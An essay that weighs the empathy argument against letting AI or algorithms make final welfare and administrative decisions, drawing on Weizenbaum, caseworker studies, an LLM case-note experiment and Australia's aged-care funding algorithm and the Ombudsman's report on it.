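# Empathy in welfare and administrative decisions, and the case against leaving the final decision to AI

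## The argument and the terms it uses

Public bodies decide who gets a pension, a care package or a housing payment, which debts people must repay, and who gets a second chance after a missed deadline. Software now does part of that work, and in some programmes it does all of it. One common objection to giving software the last word appeals to empathy: certain decisions need someone who can see the matter from the other person's side, no machine can do that, and so a human official should decide. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on Australian social services, reports the objection in nearly these terms. Automated systems cannot bridge the "empathy gap", critics hold, and dealings with vulnerable claimants should therefore stay in human hands. (A claimant is a person who asks a public body for a benefit, a service or relief, or from whom it demands money.)

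The objection to leaving the final decision to AI combines claims about law, machines and how officials behave in practice. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

### A late claim, from form to review

An invented case helps to distinguish these terms. A woman leaves her job to look after her mother at home. She can claim a carer's allowance, but the law gives her three months from the first day of care to do so. She claims five weeks after the deadline because her mother was dying, and her mother dies before the agency opens the claim. If she had "good cause" for the delay, the law accepts the claim and the agency pays her for the whole period of care. Otherwise she gets nothing. In the box for reasons, she has written one line about her mother. The agency's log also records that she opened the online form in the second month and left it unfinished.

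Software can be used at every stage of a claim. A chatbot, for example, may guide a claimant through the application form. Australia's disability insurance agency designed one, named Nadia, to take over some dealings with claimants and adjust to the emotions they conveyed. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, the agency stopped at a pilot because of the risk of error, not any lack of warmth. Nadia had to learn from a large number of real clients, and a single wrong decision could upset a disabled person's life.

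Next, someone has to establish the facts: when the care began, how many hours a week it took, and when the mother died. Programs can sort the supporting documents and match dates against other government records. A caseworker (here, any official who deals with a claimant's case, including an assessor) can also establish facts by telephone. The next step is arithmetic. Counting the days shows that the claim is late, and a calculator can work out the weekly rate. Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, has two programs for calculating debts, ADEX and MultiCal, and their print-outs contain so many acronyms that claimants struggle to follow them.

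The remaining step is to judge whether a dying mother, with a half-finished form on the record, amounts to good cause. That judgement settles the final decision, meaning the decision that takes legal effect unless someone later reviews it. The woman receives a letter and can ask for a review, first inside the agency and then before a tribunal. These reviews should not be relied on heavily. Internal reviewers at Centrelink often concentrate on very basic sources of error, such as whether a claimant has a partner, and external tribunals correct only a tiny share of mistakes. In the case of Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, they corrected 0.05 per cent.

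### What the software is, and how much it settles

How well a program could handle the woman's one line depends on the kind of program. A rules-based algorithm follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. It will always identify the claim as late, but it can consider her reason only if someone has already included that reason in a list of options. A list that includes "bereavement" may have no option for the weeks before a death.

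A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to give each new case a score or a category. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate from a person's characteristics the probability of long unemployment. A Flemish tool with the same purpose uses machine learning on very large data sets. *The Automated Welfare State* notes that such predictions are much better than chance but misclassify some people and do not identify causes. In one study of the Flemish tool, jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classified as high-risk. For the late claim, a predictive model could estimate how often officials had accepted the reasons of people with similar files, but the claimant's own reason would count only to the extent that it matched something in the data.

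A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. It can take her sentence, the hospital's letter and the wording of the statute and write a page on good cause that reads like a tribunal's. The old objection that software cannot handle a reason nobody foresaw is therefore much weaker here. But this ability does not settle whether the model understands the case, and Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, points out that the chain of reasoning in such systems often remains opaque.

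Any of these programs can be used for decision support, where software informs or recommends and a person makes the final decision, or for automated decisions, where no person decides the case. Much practice falls between the two, and there the override matters most. An override is the caseworker's power to replace the software's result. Employment services in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia leave the caseworker in control of the profiling tool. Australian caseworkers have little room to depart from the band that the classification instrument assigns, and assessors in Australian aged care cannot change their tool's result.

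Officials with real power to override a machine may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But officials sometimes resist the software. When Ontario introduced a welfare program to curb supposed over-generosity, caseworkers devised complicated work-arounds to regain the authority they had lost to the software.

### Rules, open standards and discretion

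Whether the woman's claim came late is a rule-bound decision, meaning that the outcome follows from the rule once the facts are known. "Good cause" and "undue hardship" are open standards, legal tests that need a value judgement to apply. Discretion is a legal power to choose between outcomes once the facts are settled. An official with discretion to waive or collect a debt acts lawfully either way, whereas an official who finds good cause for the late claim must pay it. Some statutes also contain a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule when its effect would be too harsh.

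These distinctions have legal consequences. *The Automated Welfare State* warns that automating a discretionary decision may amount to a failure to exercise the discretion lawfully. If a formula fixes the answer, the official has not made the choice that the statute requires.

Whether a decision "needs" empathy depends partly on how the test is written, and a government that wants to automate the decision can rewrite the test first. Australia's invalid pension once depended on whether a particular applicant was actually 85 per cent incapacitated for work. In the 1990s the government replaced that inquiry with minimum scores under impairment tables and a theoretical question about whether people with that class of impairment could do any job anywhere in the country. This removed most of the judgement from the decision without any use of AI and, together with associated changes, significantly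 reduced the number of people who qualified.

### Empathy and compassion

Empathy means understanding another person's situation from their point of view, with or without sharing their feelings. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks, feels and needs. Affective empathy is feeling some of what they feel. Compassion is concern for another person's good that moves one to help, whether or not one shares their feelings.

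A person can easily have one of these without the others. Suppose one caseworker reads the woman's line and understands, without feeling any emotion, that people at a deathbed do not think about forms. He suspects that the application is unfinished because she was interrupted, and he calls her to check. A second, who lost her own mother last year, feels intense grief and never looks at the log. A third finds the delay baffling but wants to help, and looks for a provision that would allow it. The first caseworker has learned the most about whether the woman had good cause.

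Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, takes the cognitive view of empathy, treating it as a process that lets people understand a situation from someone else's perspective. She derives from it a duty of public authorities to gather multiple perspectives on citizens' needs. She says she is not asking for individualised justice or regular exceptions, but she does want agencies to forgive good-faith mistakes in limited circumstances. Understanding alone does not produce forgiveness, because an official may see exactly why someone was late and still refuse to help. The official also needs a reason to help, whether compassion or a rule that sets out what to do.

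### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case against leaving such decisions to AI runs as follows, with the findings that would defeat each step.

1. Nobody can make certain decisions well, or rightly, without empathy. "Well" concerns the result: does the woman get money that the law intends for her? That half of the claim fails if decision-makers without empathy do just as well on the same cases, say with a careful checklist of reasons for delay. "Rightly" concerns what the state owes her whatever the result. No accuracy figure can refute it, and an opponent has to argue that she suffers no wrong when a correct answer comes from something that understood nothing.

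2. AI tools lack empathy. If the word means cognitive empathy, tests could show this to be false, by measuring how well a system works out what claimants think and need. If it means affective empathy, good performance settles little, since a system might describe grief perfectly and feel none. An opponent can also concede the point and reply that the missing kind is one the decision can do without.

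3. Nothing else in the process supplies it. Ranchordás herself names two other places for empathy: before any decision, in the design of forms and systems, and afterwards, when someone gathers the perspectives that an automated system ignored. If the drafters of the allowance had written that a parent's last illness always counts as good cause, a plain rules-based program could pay the woman. A defender of this step must show that drafters cannot foresee enough of the cases that matter, and that review comes too late or reaches too few.

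4. The people who would decide instead do use empathy, and its benefits exceed its costs. Here the evidence has to come from real offices. The step falls if caseworkers with full desks and weekly targets never ring the woman, or if they understand claimants who resemble them and misjudge the others. It also falls if empathy helps some people at too high a price in delay and unequal treatment for everyone else.

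5. So AI should not make these decisions finally. This follows only if "empathy" keeps one meaning throughout. It is easy to slide: cognitive empathy makes the opening claim plausible, affective empathy makes the claim about machines plausible, and the two together prove nothing. The conclusion is also narrower than its supporters sometimes suppose. It rules out automated decisions in the cases concerned, and it leaves decision support alone.

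### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early version of the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In 1966 he had created ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own words into questions. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that he was alarmed when colleagues asked for privacy to confide in the program and psychiatrists proposed using such programs with patients.

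Weizenbaum's book separates calculation from judgement. He wrote that a computer reaches its decision by logic alone and that the process can have only one outcome, so "judgment" is the wrong word for it. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, contrasts deciding, which a programmer can reduce to steps, with choosing, which draws on judgement and has room for emotion. The claim about a single outcome fits language models badly, since they usually pick words partly at random and may answer the same letter in two ways. This would hardly have troubled Weizenbaum, who granted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions but likened this to a very sophisticated coin toss. He added that they might even get some answers right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

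Weizenbaum was therefore defending the claim about deciding rightly, and better software would not refute it. Some of his reasons are stronger than others. He argued that people know some things because they have a human body, and others only because human beings have treated them as human. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to a critical review, Weizenbaum (1976) insisted that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a different socialisation, so its intelligence stays "alien" to a certain range of human affairs. This gives some support to the claim that machines lack empathy. It supports the late claim less than it seems to, because a 25-year-old caseworker who has never watched anyone die must also rely on what other people have told him.

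Weizenbaum also feared for the people machines would handle. McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured patients. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what patients lose by it. He thought that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He accepted that professionals need some distance, as a surgeon does while operating, provided they still see the patient as a whole person.

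Another argument against leaving the final decision to AI is about responsibility. Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis for challenging it. This objection would apply even to a machine with perfect empathy, and an agency could meet it by making a named official answerable for the result.

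It is also unclear how permanent he meant the ban to be. In a passage that *Judging Computation* reproduces, he wrote that since we cannot now make computers wise, we ought not now to give them "tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" allows that computers might later become wise enough for such tasks, a possibility that the argument from bodies and upbringing rules out.

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized the book's argument in a short inference: it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of those problems and empathy for them. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked, since people do better as anonymous entities in voting, for instance.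 He also saw that someone could take the view so far as to rank the worst human decision-maker above the best possible program. He put his trust in competent managers who understand the basis of a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override them, and in programs that can explain their reasoning so that such a manager can question it.

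## How empathy helps officials understand needs and apply open standards

Anyone who claims that certain decisions cannot go well without empathy has to explain what the empathy is for. It might help an official discover facts that the form leaves out and judge how much an outcome matters to the person affected. A good checklist could replace empathy in the first task and still be useless for the second, so evidence about whether one task requires empathy does not settle whether the other does.

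### Finding out what happened

Empathy can help officials decide what to ask. It led the caseworker to guess that the claimant was late because she had been interrupted, and he phoned her. Her answer may be untrue, so he still has to check it against the hospital's letter.

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) shows officials doing this kind of work at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, before large language models were widespread. For this ethnography, one researcher spent eight months at the agency, sat in on 55 meetings about children's care and interviewed 20 staff. The agency served about 900 families and used four tools that the researchers call algorithms, though they were closer to scored questionnaires than to chatbots.

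One tool listed warning signs of sex trafficking. Staff had to refer a child to a specialist team if the child showed three "at-risk" signs or one more serious sign. A supervisor described a 12-year-old boy with a history of sexual trauma who met several of the criteria. The supervisor's team had worked with him for years and understood the reasons for his behaviour, but had to refer him anyway. A case manager described a teenager with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues who looked at the tool wondered whether the boyfriend was her pimp, but the case manager knew her well and saw no need for a referral.

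In both cases staff used what they knew of a child's life to explain behaviour that looked alarming on paper. The interviews do not show whether they were right, since a teenager can mislead an adult who trusts her, and a boyfriend can mislead them both. Of the 20 staff, 13 said the list captured signs they had not considered before, such as unexplained money or clothes. But staff resented the compulsory referral. A supervisor on the specialist team that received the referrals lent their objection some support by complaining of a flood of needless calls.

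Empathy may also help an official learn more, because people are more willing to talk. Families dealing with a child-welfare agency have good reason to keep quiet, since they could lose their children. Staff told Saxena and colleagues that families saw agency workers as representatives of the state and held back anything incriminating. The case manager thought the teenager's trust, which had taken time to build, itself protected her from traffickers.

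An understanding caseworker plausibly hears more, but this evidence for it is thin. It comes from caseworkers, not families, and the researchers did not compare what people tell a sympathetic official with what they tell a brusque one or a machine. The colleagues' wish for privacy with ELIZA suggests that some people readily confide in a program. A family that fears losing its children will also have that fear whether a person or a machine asks the questions.

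### Knowing what an outcome means to someone

Australia's disability insurance scheme pays for supports that are "reasonable and necessary", and decisions about children commonly depend on the child's "best interests". Both are open standards, and an official can know every fact in the file and still not know how to apply the standard. Suppose a man who is losing his sight asks the scheme to pay for someone to take him to choir practice each week. The assessor knows the diagnosis, the distance and the fare, but another man with the same eyesight might hardly miss the choir. She still has to decide whether it is a pleasant extra for this man or the only thing that gets him out of the house.

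A consultant at the Midwestern agency described a real case in which staff placed a boy with well-off foster parents who had a five-bedroom house, a big garden and a great school nearby. He shut down completely. Staff then moved him to his aunt's two-bedroom home in Chicago, where five other children lived, and he thrived. The first home was better by any measure of resources, so the case shows that comparing resources can be a very poor way to judge a child's interests. But staff learned this only by watching the first placement fail, so the case does not show that empathy would have helped them predict it.

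With another tool, the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), the agency used a score where staff might have used this kind of judgement. Staff rated a child's behaviour over the past 30 days, and the state used the ratings to set the foster parents' pay. One child fell into manic depression every year around the holidays and needed care day and night, so a foster parent had to give up a job. For the rest of the year, the score did not reflect this. Foster parents who helped a child recover could lose income because the child's measured needs had gone down.

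Eighteen of the 20 interviewees were frustrated that CANS left them no discretion, and caseworkers routinely inflated the scores to get families more money. Much of the problem came from tying pay to the score, which gave empathetic caseworkers the same incentive as everyone else. Because of the inflated scores, some children also went to therapy they did not need. Staff understood the foster parents' position, but their response to it sometimes worked against the child's interests.

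*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how people weigh facts, using participants who had no cases of their own. In 2024 the researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public, recruited online, and asked each to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between pairs of patients and gave their reasons. Each patient was described by six facts, including the years of life the transplant would add, the number of dependants and the time on the waiting list.

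Participants often decided how much these numbers counted by considering what they would mean in somebody's life. One reasoned that a parent who lived ten more years would leave behind a young adult rather than a child. Another declined to distinguish between one dependant and two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. Such reasoning fits badly with a common type of model that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the points. Four participants also changed their minds as they talked, so a model of their preferences would have to capture something that was still changing.

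This is evidence against simple scoring, but a more flexible program could handle thresholds and facts that matter only in combination. People also don't always judge better when they depart from arithmetic. It is worse for two children to be bereaved than one, and the participant who refused to count may have missed this because of a vivid sense of the suffering.

### What the interviews can support

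Keswani and colleagues ended each interview by asking about AI. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought it could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and significant human oversight. The researchers report that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision, but they cite only six people for that view. Two participants worried about a lack of empathy, and one of them found nothing scarier than an AI with no sense that a person's life has value. Another participant saw a similar lack of feeling as an advantage, because a computer could do the "cold math" and spare the human any guilt.

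The figure of six is hard to interpret because the interviewers asked whether AI could help medical professionals, which assumes the professionals are in charge. Participants who never mentioned the final decision might have held any view on it. The study therefore shows a strong wish for oversight in a small group, but it does not show how many of them would refuse an automated decision.

Interviews are good at bringing out reasons that a survey designer would not have thought to list, such as how old a child will be when a parent dies. But they are a poor measure of how common a reason is, since each person in a group of 20 accounts for five percentage points. They also cannot show whether the reasons people give are the ones that led to their decisions, or whether they decided well. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people may reason differently when a real patient is waiting, and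 that volunteers for an online interview may be unusually open to technology.

The child-welfare study has a partial safeguard because the researcher watched staff at work for months and could ask them about what he had seen. His observations support the claim that teams picked out different facts in different cases, but watching meetings cannot show whether the children did better as a result.

### Judging by comparison, with too little time

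Caseworkers do this weighing while other people wait. The political scientist Michael Lipsky made "street-level bureaucrats" the standard term for social workers, police officers, teachers and others who deal with the public face to face. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, he contrasts them with a drill sergeant, who can teach recruits to march in step without knowing anything about their state of mind. Street-level bureaucrats must use discretion to respond to individuals, but their working conditions push them towards mass processing.

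Frontline officials cope by relying on routines and simplified pictures of their clients. These shortcuts sometimes favour the client, but together they can turn a policy away from its intended direction, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's page on its book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. In an office that handles carer's allowance, one such shortcut might be to assume that people who abandon the form were never serious about claiming. This saves a few minutes per file, but the official never asks why the person stopped, and so never learns about the dying mother.

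In *When the State Meets the Street* (2018), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka draws heavily on his experience of working at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States, as Ehrett notes in a review of the same title. Zacka describes the choices that officials in this kind of work face, such as whether to go out of their way for a particularly disadvantaged client or offer only the level of service that they could repeat for everyone.

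According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018), Zacka found that case managers usually compare a new case with familiar ones, looking for morally important similarities and differences, rather than starting from principles. Empathy may also help officials notice which similarities matter. The woman's claim looks like any other late claim if an official considers only the dates, but an official who understands what she went through in the weeks before the deadline may see it as closer to the case of a man who missed an appointment because he was in intensive care. Colleagues can challenge a bad comparison, and their challenges are more useful in an office that accommodates people of different moral temperaments.

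Zacka does not think more concern for clients is always better. He writes that the dilemmas are emotionally draining and that officials find it hard not to feel complicit in the system's failings. Some burn out, and many others narrow their idea of the job, often without noticing, until the conflict distresses them less. According to the LSE review, he regards three dispositions as pathological: indifference, enforcement and caregiving. Caregiving is included because officials also owe people fairness, respect and reasonable speed, and an official absorbed in one client's troubles can fail everyone else in the queue.

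### A language model reads the case notes

By 2026 researchers could ask how much of a caseworker's understanding a language model might recover from written records. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open for too long, and obtained the records of 720 families. Most families had a service plan with specific activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and caseworkers added notes on visits, calls and emails.

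The researchers had a model summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether it showed work or progress on a planned activity. They tested the model on 100 cases, 25 from each of four duration bands. One of the researchers also read all 6,031 notes and labelled them by hand, taking the ambiguous ones to two co-authors who worked at the agency.

The model and the human reader agreed on 80 per cent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 per cent in the two longest bands. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by luck and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60 for the shortest cases, 0.40 for those of roughly eight to thirteen months and 0.47 for the longest. The model's typical error was to classify notes as showing progress when the reader saw none. In the band with the lowest kappa, it did so for 47 per cent of the notes the reader had marked as irrelevant.

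Many of the model's mistakes had nothing to do with empathy. It did not recognise a hospital's acronym, or a psychiatric form that any local caseworker would know. Because the researchers had removed names for privacy, it also attributed one parent's actions to another, whereas the human reader could usually use pronouns and context to tell them apart. Moon and colleagues used a single small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to keep sensitive files on their own machines. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and better instructions or a reference file of local terms would probably have helped even this one.

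Other notes were difficult for people too. One plan called for the agency to connect two separated parents with a family mediator. The parents quarrelled so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them personally, although mediation was not part of the job. The co-authors from the agency thought that management might not count this as progress on the plan, but they also knew that caseworkers step outside their duties to build a relationship with a family. In the longest cases, events often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer travel to see a child, and the notes turned to problems that the plan had never mentioned.

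Moon and colleagues conclude that language models should assist caseworkers, not replace them. Their experiment supports only part of this. A small model read complicated files unreliably, which is a good reason not to let that model close a case. The experiment did not test whether the model understood what the parents were going through. The mediation note would also have puzzled a reader with perfect empathy for both parents, because people at the agency could reasonably disagree about what to count.

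### Damasio's patients

A more ambitious argument comes from neurology. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio discussed patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps connect emotion with choice. MacCleery (2026) retells the finding in an opinion piece about AI, *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*. Many of these patients could still analyse a problem, weigh evidence and explain the trade-offs, but they could not reach a good decision, or any decision at all.

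Damasio's explanation is that people's bodies respond when they imagine the outcome of each option, and he called these responses "somatic markers". One option feels dangerous and another feels like a relief, often before any conscious reasoning, and comparing these feelings helps end deliberation. Without them, a patient can keep listing pros and cons without reaching a decision.

If this is right, it undermines the idea that officials decide best when they feel nothing. It tells us less about machines, because damage to one part of a brain shows what the rest of that brain depends on, and software may reach decisions by another route. A rules-based program handling a late claim follows its instructions to the end and produces a result, so it does not share the patients' inability to settle on anything. Software might still make bad choices like theirs, and the way to find out is to examine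 its decisions.

The patients' loss of somatic markers is also different from a loss of empathy. A somatic marker is a person's own bodily response to an imagined outcome, and a caseworker may have reliable warning signals about risks to his own career yet feel nothing for the woman whose mother has died. Applying Damasio's work to empathy requires the further assumption that officials respond in the same way to outcomes that will affect a stranger. Some surely do, but the patients' cases don't show that all officials do, or that those who do choose better for the stranger.

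When asked whether AI could be conscious, Damasio answered that we would have to give machines "a bit of vulnerability that they don't have". MacCleery takes the argument further by inferring from this that a being needs physical vulnerability and pain before it can have the kind of empathy that seeks to avoid harm to others. This claim about affective empathy could matter a great deal to someone who thinks only a creature that can suffer may rightly decide about another's suffering, which is close to Weizenbaum's position. But it is circular as an argument that machines will choose badly.

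It is still useful to ask where priorities come from. If feelings help people decide which considerations matter more, then a program must get its priorities from designers, training data or written rules. The kidney interviews suggest that these priorities are difficult to write down. Most participants said that a system of weights matched their thinking, but when the interviewers asked about the weights, they could only say which facts mattered more.

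### Whether better data could do the same work

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and reply that the official needs only cognitive empathy, which is a way of getting information. On this view, fuller records or longer interviews would give the agency the same information.

The sceptic is largely right about fact-finding. One consultant at the Midwestern agency did not find risk scores useful but wanted to see whether a family had been in drug and alcohol services, because families did not always say what they needed. A proper CANS assessment requires conversations with teachers and others in the child's life, but staff with heavy caseloads spoke only to the foster parents. They might have learned more from another hour and a plain list of questions than from any amount of sensitivity without the extra time.

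A good form can also make the people who fill it in more understanding. Staff at the agency much preferred a home-grown tool called the Seven Essential Ingredients, which a team used to discuss a child's trauma, relationships and other areas of life before agreeing on a plan. It prompted them to ask what had happened to the child instead of what was wrong with them. A supervisor with 22 years' experience said that learning about trauma had given staff more empathy and led them to put in extra effort. The tool came with training, expert supervision and specialist advice, so it is not known how much of the effect was due to the form.

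The sceptic's case is weaker where a need is new. If a child falls ill every holiday season, somebody first has to notice the pattern by connecting a foster parent's resignation, a date and a child who seems fine today. After that, anyone can add a box for seasonal crises to the form. Records contain what earlier officials thought worth asking, and a longer interview helps only if the interviewer recognises that an unexpected answer is important. A machine might learn to do this too, and testing it would show whether it can.

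A more detailed file helps an assessor understand a person's needs more than it helps the assessor weigh them. An assessor may understand exactly what his choir means to a man who is losing his sight and still give it no weight. An open standard can itself give officials a reason to count such things. A "best interests" test, for example, requires an official to give weight to the child's good, whatever the official feels.

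The remaining argument for affective empathy is that people cannot judge how bad a loss is unless they feel a little of it. The evidence from Damasio's patients makes this worth considering, but the case of the participant who would not count dependants suggests that feeling can also distort these judgements. A fair test, which none of the studies here included, would give officials who differ in affective empathy the same full files and compare their estimates of each loss with the claimants' own reports.

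## The Australian aged-care tool whose result assessors cannot change

An official may understand a person's situation well and still have no power to act on it. Assessors in Australian aged care have been in this position since 1 November 2025. They interview older people who want help to keep living at home, and enter the answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The program calculates how much care funding each person can receive, and the assessor must accept the result even if it looks badly wrong.

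### From the interview to a level of funding

The assessor asks a structured set of questions and, depending on the answers, may also use one or more of 11 validated scales, which are standard tests that researchers have checked for accuracy. The scales in a 2023 trial of the tool covered mobility, depression, incontinence and memory, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. One of them, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, is for Indigenous Australians.

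This stage still depends heavily on the assessor. A man who fears that any sign of weakness will put him in a nursing home may say that he cooks every day. An assessor who guesses why he says so can ask to see the kitchen, but not over the phone. In *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, Weisenberger (2026) reports that one in four people never meet their assessor because they are assessed by phone.

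The calculation that follows has three layers. The first covers what the person can and cannot do, and the second covers how much of the necessary help they already get. The third adds "compounding factors", which make life more complicated for one person than for another with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that combine several facts using weights estimated from data. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. Unlike a chatbot, it should always produce the same level of funding from the same answers.

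A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. People in the urgent category receive their full budget when funding becomes available. Others may start on interim funding, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025) sets at 60 per cent of the approved amount.

Formally, a human official called an "assessment delegate" still makes the final decision, approving the services and setting the funding level. But as the department reads the Rules, the criteria for each level are so prescriptive that the delegate cannot approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produced. A clerk applying the same criteria by hand could not approve a different level either.

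### What one level is worth

Support at Home, the programme that pays for this care, has eight levels of ongoing funding. The annual sums below, in Australian dollars, come from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) and applied from 1 July 2026. The difference between one level and the next is the amount a person loses each year if the algorithm places them one level too low.

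| Level the person needs | Annual budget | Annual loss if placed one level lower | Share of budget lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | – | – |
| 2 | $16,451 | $5,441 | 33% |
| 3 | $22,537 | $6,085 | 27% |
| 4 | $30,469 | $7,932 | 26% |
| 5 | $40,730 | $10,261 | 25% |
| 6 | $49,365 | $8,636 | 17% |
| 7 | $59,660 | $10,295 | 17% |
| 8 | $80,137 | $20,477 | 26% |

A woman who needs level 4 and gets level 3 loses about $153 a week. Not all of that would have bought care, because 10 per cent of every budget goes to care management, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Funding for Support at Home*. The rates rose slightly on 1 October 2026. An error in the other direction costs the government the same amount, and while money is short, someone else may wait longer as a result.

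### How assessors lost the override

The day before the new programme began, the department issued a revised assessment manual. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend a place in a residential home or some short-term help, such as end-of-life care at home. They were not to use the override to change the level of someone's ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4.

The button stayed, but according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an assessor who pressed it would have to give a reason. Officials would monitor its use and raise any departures from the guidance with the assessor's employer. They promised to take a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Citing legal advice, the department presented the change as a clarification of what the new Rules already required.

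Officials also prepared answers to awkward questions. One was how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The suggested reply was that it rested on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors would still use their judgement when filling in the tool, and that the department would keep the results under review. Another was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. The suggested answer described the three layers and added that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding. It mentioned no hardship clause, so an unusual circumstance counts only if one of the layers already covers it.

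### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from the decision notice to ask the department to reconsider. About 800 people had asked by late March 2026, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up that pace, about one assessment in a hundred led to a request in the first five months.

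That figure cannot serve as an error rate, because many people too frail to manage at home will also be too frail to appeal. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, a spring 2026 article, notes that families often do not know which scores led to the result. They may not realise there is anything to contest.

Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Claimants therefore won something in 59 per cent of the 224 cases that reached a ruling. This rate is high, but people with good cases are more likely to persist. It is also unclear what the reviewers were correcting. If the Rules bind reviewers as tightly as they bind delegates, reviewers can correct a wrong answer about how far somebody can walk, but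 they cannot decide that the formula gives too little to a person whose answers are all accurate.

Assessors and families have complained about the results themselves. Healthed cites media reports of older people who dropped a level when they were reassessed, although their needs had grown. In a petition titled *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the partner of someone with a brain tumour writes that the patient was on level 3 of the old four-level scheme and is now on level 3 of 8. People who moved from the old level 3 without reassessment get $43,149 a year, while the new level 3 provides $22,537, so the patient's budget would have fallen by nearly half. The couple say they will have to give up the physiotherapy that helps the patient stand and walk. A petition is a weak source, and even an accurate account would not show which budget was right.

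Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, has described her "fury" that the department turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. Her objection is to making the result binding, so it does not show whether the tool's questions are good.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also confirmed that current law does not allow assessors to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate.

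Anderson found that the public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries turn into a funding level, and said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. He also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, and one on having a body to audit them. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* adds that the department did not enforce the quality checks in its contracts with assessment organisations or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

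Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as saying that the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created, and that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

A department official had disputed the "black box" label a year earlier, writing in an October 2025 email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The two positions are compatible, because outsiders cannot check even a simple formula until the department publishes it. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

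The main one of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so Orange City Life's summary that "many" outcomes were inappropriate cannot be based on a measured rate. In April, the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia had warned in its statement *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone risked missing the central issue. The report does contain individual cases. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one family's complaint that a mother with a progressive neurological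 disease and considerable needs faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a case is a good reason to check how the priority algorithm handles diseases that advance quickly, but it cannot show how many people are affected.

### The department's case for a fixed result

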